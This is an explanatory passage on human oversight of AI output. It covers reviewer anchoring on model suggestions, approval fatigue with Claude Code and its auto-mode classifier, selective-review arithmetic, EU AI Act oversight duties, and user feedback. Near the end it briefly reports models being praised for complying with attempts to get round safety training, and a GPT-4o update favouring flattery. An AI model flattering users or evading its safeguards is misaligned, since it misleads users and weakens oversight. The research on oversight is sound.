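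Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) did an update restricted to generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the numbers. The agents found 1,955 results in 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53), but the combinations did worse than the better of people or AI alone (−0.35).

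The second comparison could use only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Such a study can show that a tool helps its users, but not whether the users improve on what the tool does alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of their automated process, and the results varied widely between studies, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular hospital or office. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers help has to test the reviewers alone, the AI alone, and the two together on its own work.

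### Whether reviewers judge independently

Reviewers who see a model's answer first may shift their own answers towards it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this with 410 paid annotators. They read excerpts from community conversations, most of them about COVID-19 vaccination in New York, and marked which themes from a list applied, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1. Five people labelled each of the 200 excerpts in a set, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

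Annotators who did not see GPT-4's suggestions chose 40% of the labels it had suggested for the New York conversations. Those who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not noticeably weaken the effect. Highlighting the suggested labels in advance increased agreement the most, with the share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five annotators rising from 8% to 38%.

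The suggestions also changed the findings. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people had based their vaccine decision on data. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which moved this motive from the rarest in its group to a tie for second most common. A health department would form different ideas about what persuades people depending on which set of labels it read.

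Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of labels using F1, the measure described earlier for HealthBench's grader. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The models had not changed, so the apparent improvement came entirely from the labels.

These tasks are subjective, and the suggestions may sometimes have been better than the crowd's own labels. The annotators did not become careless, as they failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without. But labels that a model has influenced cannot show how good that model is. Checking agreement between reviewers would not reveal the problem, because the suggestions had raised agreement.

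The annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but worked no faster, even though saving time is the usual reason for having people review a model's labels. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and between 66 and 91 seconds with help, but an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain some of the difference.

Asking reviewers for their own answer first should protect some of their independence. Cheng, Chan and colleagues used this order in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), with 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each participant answered questions from the US medical licensing examination, read a model's analysis and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the models, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81%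 of cases.

When participants started with a wrong answer and the model was right, they switched to the right answer only 36.4% of the time, and when they started with a right answer and the model was wrong, they switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time. They would have done better by copying the models, whose answers were right in 65.0% of cases. People can therefore make a human-model combination less accurate by ignoring good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

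Among participants who explained changing their answers, the most common reason was that they regarded the AI as an expert source, which Cheng and colleagues coded in 58.9% of the explanations. One participant had correctly chosen to leave a patient's earwax alone because the patient could hear well, then changed the answer after the model's response mentioned possible undiagnosed hearing loss.

This experiment does not test the answer-first order, because no participant saw the analysis before answering. The participants were online recruits whose training the researchers did not verify, and their initial score of 45.7% suggests many were far below the level of a practising doctor. The result is best read as evidence about reviewers who know less than the model they review.

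### Time, knowledge and authority

Coding agents provide the most data on approval because they constantly ask users to approve actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and by default it used to ask before each of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

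Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone does not prove carelessness. Most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if the other 3% were bad. To test decisions with a known right answer, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

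Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a classifier, a separate model trained to block risky actions, decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses. The testers caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. A person reviewing the same requests after the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

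Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, and some features of the test favour the classifier. Testers worked in an artificial environment where dangerous commands could not harm anything they cared about. Anthropic did not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The decline during long sessions is harder to dismiss because the evidence for it comes from comparing testers with other testers in the same conditions.

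Users of the real product also avoid approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off entirely. A company can count these people as in the loop even though they no longer approve those commands.

Users are much more critical when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task, and they reject 39% of plans. Anthropic did not show that the rejected plans were bad, and some users may have wanted a different approach. But users are well placed to make this decision, because a developer knows better than the agent what the software is for. Approving a routine command for the fortieth time draws on very little knowledge that the agent lacks.

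Experienced users seem to move from approving an agent's actions towards monitoring them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The increase in sessions without approvals could also arise because the most trusting users are the ones who keep using the product.

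Laboratory studies provide little evidence about reviewers' authority, because the participant's answer nearly always stands. In a company, a reviewer may formally be able to reject an answer but have a quota that leaves one minute per answer. Some decisions are also beyond any single reviewer's authority. Tallam gives the example of reviewers who disagree over whether a customer-service bot should offer an immediate refund or suggest repairs first. This is a question of business policy, and a majority vote among contractors is a poor way to settle it.

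### An example with 10,000 answers

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a model writes 10,000 answers and 400 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong answers they read, but also spoils 2% of the right ones by changing a correct dose or deleting a true statement that looks odd.

If the reviewer reads all 10,000 answers, they correct 240 errors and leave 160. They also spoil 2% of the 9,600 right answers, which adds 192 errors, for a total of 352. That is only 48 fewer errors than before the review.

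Now suppose an automatic check flags 2,000 answers as doubtful, and these contain 320 of the 400 errors. The reviewer reads only the flagged answers. They correct 192 errors, miss 128, and introduce errors into about 34 of the 1,680 correct answers. The other 80 errors were never flagged, so about 242 errors remain in total.

| Policy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
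| No review | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Review 2,000 at random | 48 | 38 | 390 |
| Review everything | 240 | 192 | 352 |
| Review the flagged 2,000 | 192 | 34 | 242 |

Reading only the flagged fifth of the answers removes, on net, more than three times as many errors as reading all of them. Most of the advantage comes from the flag, as the row for random review shows. The error rate is 16% in the flagged group and 1% in the rest. If the reviewer also read the other 8,000 answers, they would correct 48 errors and introduce about 158.

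Review reduces errors only where

error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of right answers spoiled

With these figures, review reduces errors only if the error rate is above about 3.2%. If the developer improved the model so that only 200 answers were wrong, reviewing everything would leave 80 of those errors and add 196 new ones, for a total of 276, which is worse than no review. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern, in which the human contribution turns negative as the machine becomes better than the person.

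Fatigue can have the same effect. If reading 10,000 answers lowered the reviewer's correction rate from 60% to 30%, full review would leave 472 errors, more than the model made alone. At three minutes an answer, full review takes 500 hours and selective review takes 100.

The example treats all errors as equally serious, but in practice they are not. If the 80 unflagged errors included a fatal drug dose, a hospital might reasonably accept extra minor errors to catch it. Wrong rejections also vary in how much harm they do. Refusing a harmless command from a coding agent causes a short delay, so it can make sense to review risky commands even if few turn out to be dangerous.

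### Designing the review

The annotation study gives the best reason for having reviewers judge before they see the model's answer. This is simple when the output is a label, a diagnosis or a yes-or-no decision. For long texts it would mean writing everything twice, so a reviewer can instead list what a good answer must contain before checking the model's text against the list. By recording the first judgement, the organisation can also measure how good its reviewers are without the model, which is one of the three conditions it has to measure.

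Hiding the model's suggestions from specialists matters most when their judgments will set the standard for testing it. A company can let reviewers see the suggestions when the aim is a better final product, as long as it tests the result. It should not then treat those reviewers' judgments as the correct answers when it tests the model.

Written criteria help reviewers apply the same standard, as rubrics do for automatic graders, and they make omissions easier to see. If the criteria had included the deadline, Tallam's two reviewers would probably have agreed. She recommends finding out why reviewers disagree before taking a vote. If a reviewer missed a date, the organisation corrects the verdict, but if the criteria left the date out, it changes them and rechecks earlier batches. If the user's question was too vague to answer, the system should have asked for more information.

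The case for selective review rests more on arithmetic than on direct trials. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The combinations did slightly better than either people or AI alone, but the difference was far from statistically significant. In the 2026 update, studies with some division of labour had better results than those without it. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, since the studies may have differed in other ways.

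Anthropic's auto mode uses this approach. Its classifier decides routine cases and returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that customers depend on).

The results then depend on what triggers the flag. A model's own confidence may be a poor trigger, since GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less closely after post-training. Whatever the trigger, someone has to check a random sample of the unflagged answers. In the example, a careful check of 400 of the 8,000 unflagged answers would find about four errors. That result is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%, or roughly 20 to 200 missed errors, so a small sample can show that a flag is missing a large share of errors but can't precisely measure how many a good flag misses.

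Reviewers need testing as well, and Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can test them in a way that approval rates cannot. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. Planted correct answers are just as important, because the result in the example depended on the 2% of right answers that the reviewer spoiled. A reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on a test that contained only errors. The planted items have to appear both early and late in a session because reviewers' attention falls as it goes on.

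Tallam suggests that buyers of AI systems ask who judged the outputs, whether they had already seen the model's suggestions, which criteria they used, how often they disagreed and when anyone last updated the reference answers. She cites an analysis of 284 research papers on generated text, more than half of which did not report whether the human reviewers agreed. Companies selling AI systems are unlikely to disclose more than researchers do.

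### What European law requires

Human oversight is also a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or judge a person's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the law calls automation bias.

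Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. It comes closest for systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules do not cover an ordinary chatbot unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

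The law therefore names most of the conditions that approval needs, but it is less certain that a provider can create them by design. Schroeder and colleagues told some annotators that the suggestions came from AI, and those annotators followed them about as often as the rest. Knowing a suggestion's source is not the same as being trained in automation bias, but the result suggests that a notice on the screen will not be enough. Testing overseers with planted errors would give a provider much better evidence of whether they can do the job.

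These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Users' ratings after release

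The usual objection to training models on users' reactions is that users rarely give any, even though they see far more answers than any team of reviewers. Adobe's post *Feedback by design* (2026) reports that only 3.89% of more than a million ChatGPT conversations contained user feedback. The figure comes from the research paper behind the post, *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which took it from *WildFeedback* (2024), a dataset drawn from real conversations. The paper gives the underlying numbers as 38,992 conversations out of 1.02 million, which is closer to 3.8%.

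Other researchers have found much more feedback by defining it more broadly. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) also counted it as feedback when a user rephrased a request or asked for something the answer should have included. They read 300 conversations of at least two turns from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and reported that about 30% contained feedback.

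The choice of conversations matters as much as the definition. An automatic method applied to the whole collection of a million conversations found feedback in 115,312, which is 34% of the 334,319 conversations long enough to contain any, but less than 12% of the million. The method was also unreliable. In a test against the hand-labelled cases, only 43% of the passages it marked were feedback.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. In 30 of them, the user's second message contained feedback in the broad sense. So people often correct chatbots but seldom evaluate them. These counts cover only what users write, and therefore the 3.89% does not measure how often people click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

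The feedback that does exist is mostly negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found about 15 negative cases for every positive one, and pointed out that a correction helps the user get a better answer while thanks do not. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random. In some examples, users praised a model for not refusing an improper request, including attempts to get round its safety training. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some answers to improper requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had already shown how thumbs-up data can favour flattery.

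Experiments on training with such feedback have had mixed results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on answers that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' 69% to 81.5% of the time. But the originals were base models, which improve with almost any set of example conversations. Shi and colleagues built WildFeedback and reported that training on it brought models closer to users' preferences.

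Liu and colleagues used what unhappy users had asked for to write better answers, then trained a model on those answers. The model improved on a test of short questions written by researchers but not on a test of longer, more complex ones. They also had a strong model answer requests with and without the user's complaint. An automatic judge preferred the answers written with the complaint only 48% of the time, even when it could see the complaint. Peng, Qi and colleagues are more selective in *WildReward*, filtering the conversations down to 186,000 instances before training a reward model.

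Companies can use user feedback without training a model on it. FINOS's *Human feedback loop*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists these simpler uses first. A company can rewrite the system's instructions, correct a source document that keeps producing bad answers, or watch for a fall in quality after the supplier changes the model. Edits to instructions and documents are easier to inspect and undo than changes to the model's parameters. Where constant requests for ratings would annoy users, the guidance suggests collecting detailed feedback from a small group of specialists. It also suggests having people check a sample of any AI judge's verdicts, with a larger sample where mistakes are more serious.

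A better interface can also improve the feedback users write. Sharma, Zhang and their co-authors built a version of ChatGPT in which people could attach comments to particular passages, compare two answers side by side and get help wording complaints. In a trial with 20 people, the share of feedback that told the model what to do rose from 66% to 91%, and the share that referred to the user's goal rose from 32% to 58%. Participants found this version more tiring than the ordinary interface, and the researchers did not test whether training a model on the richer comments would improve it.
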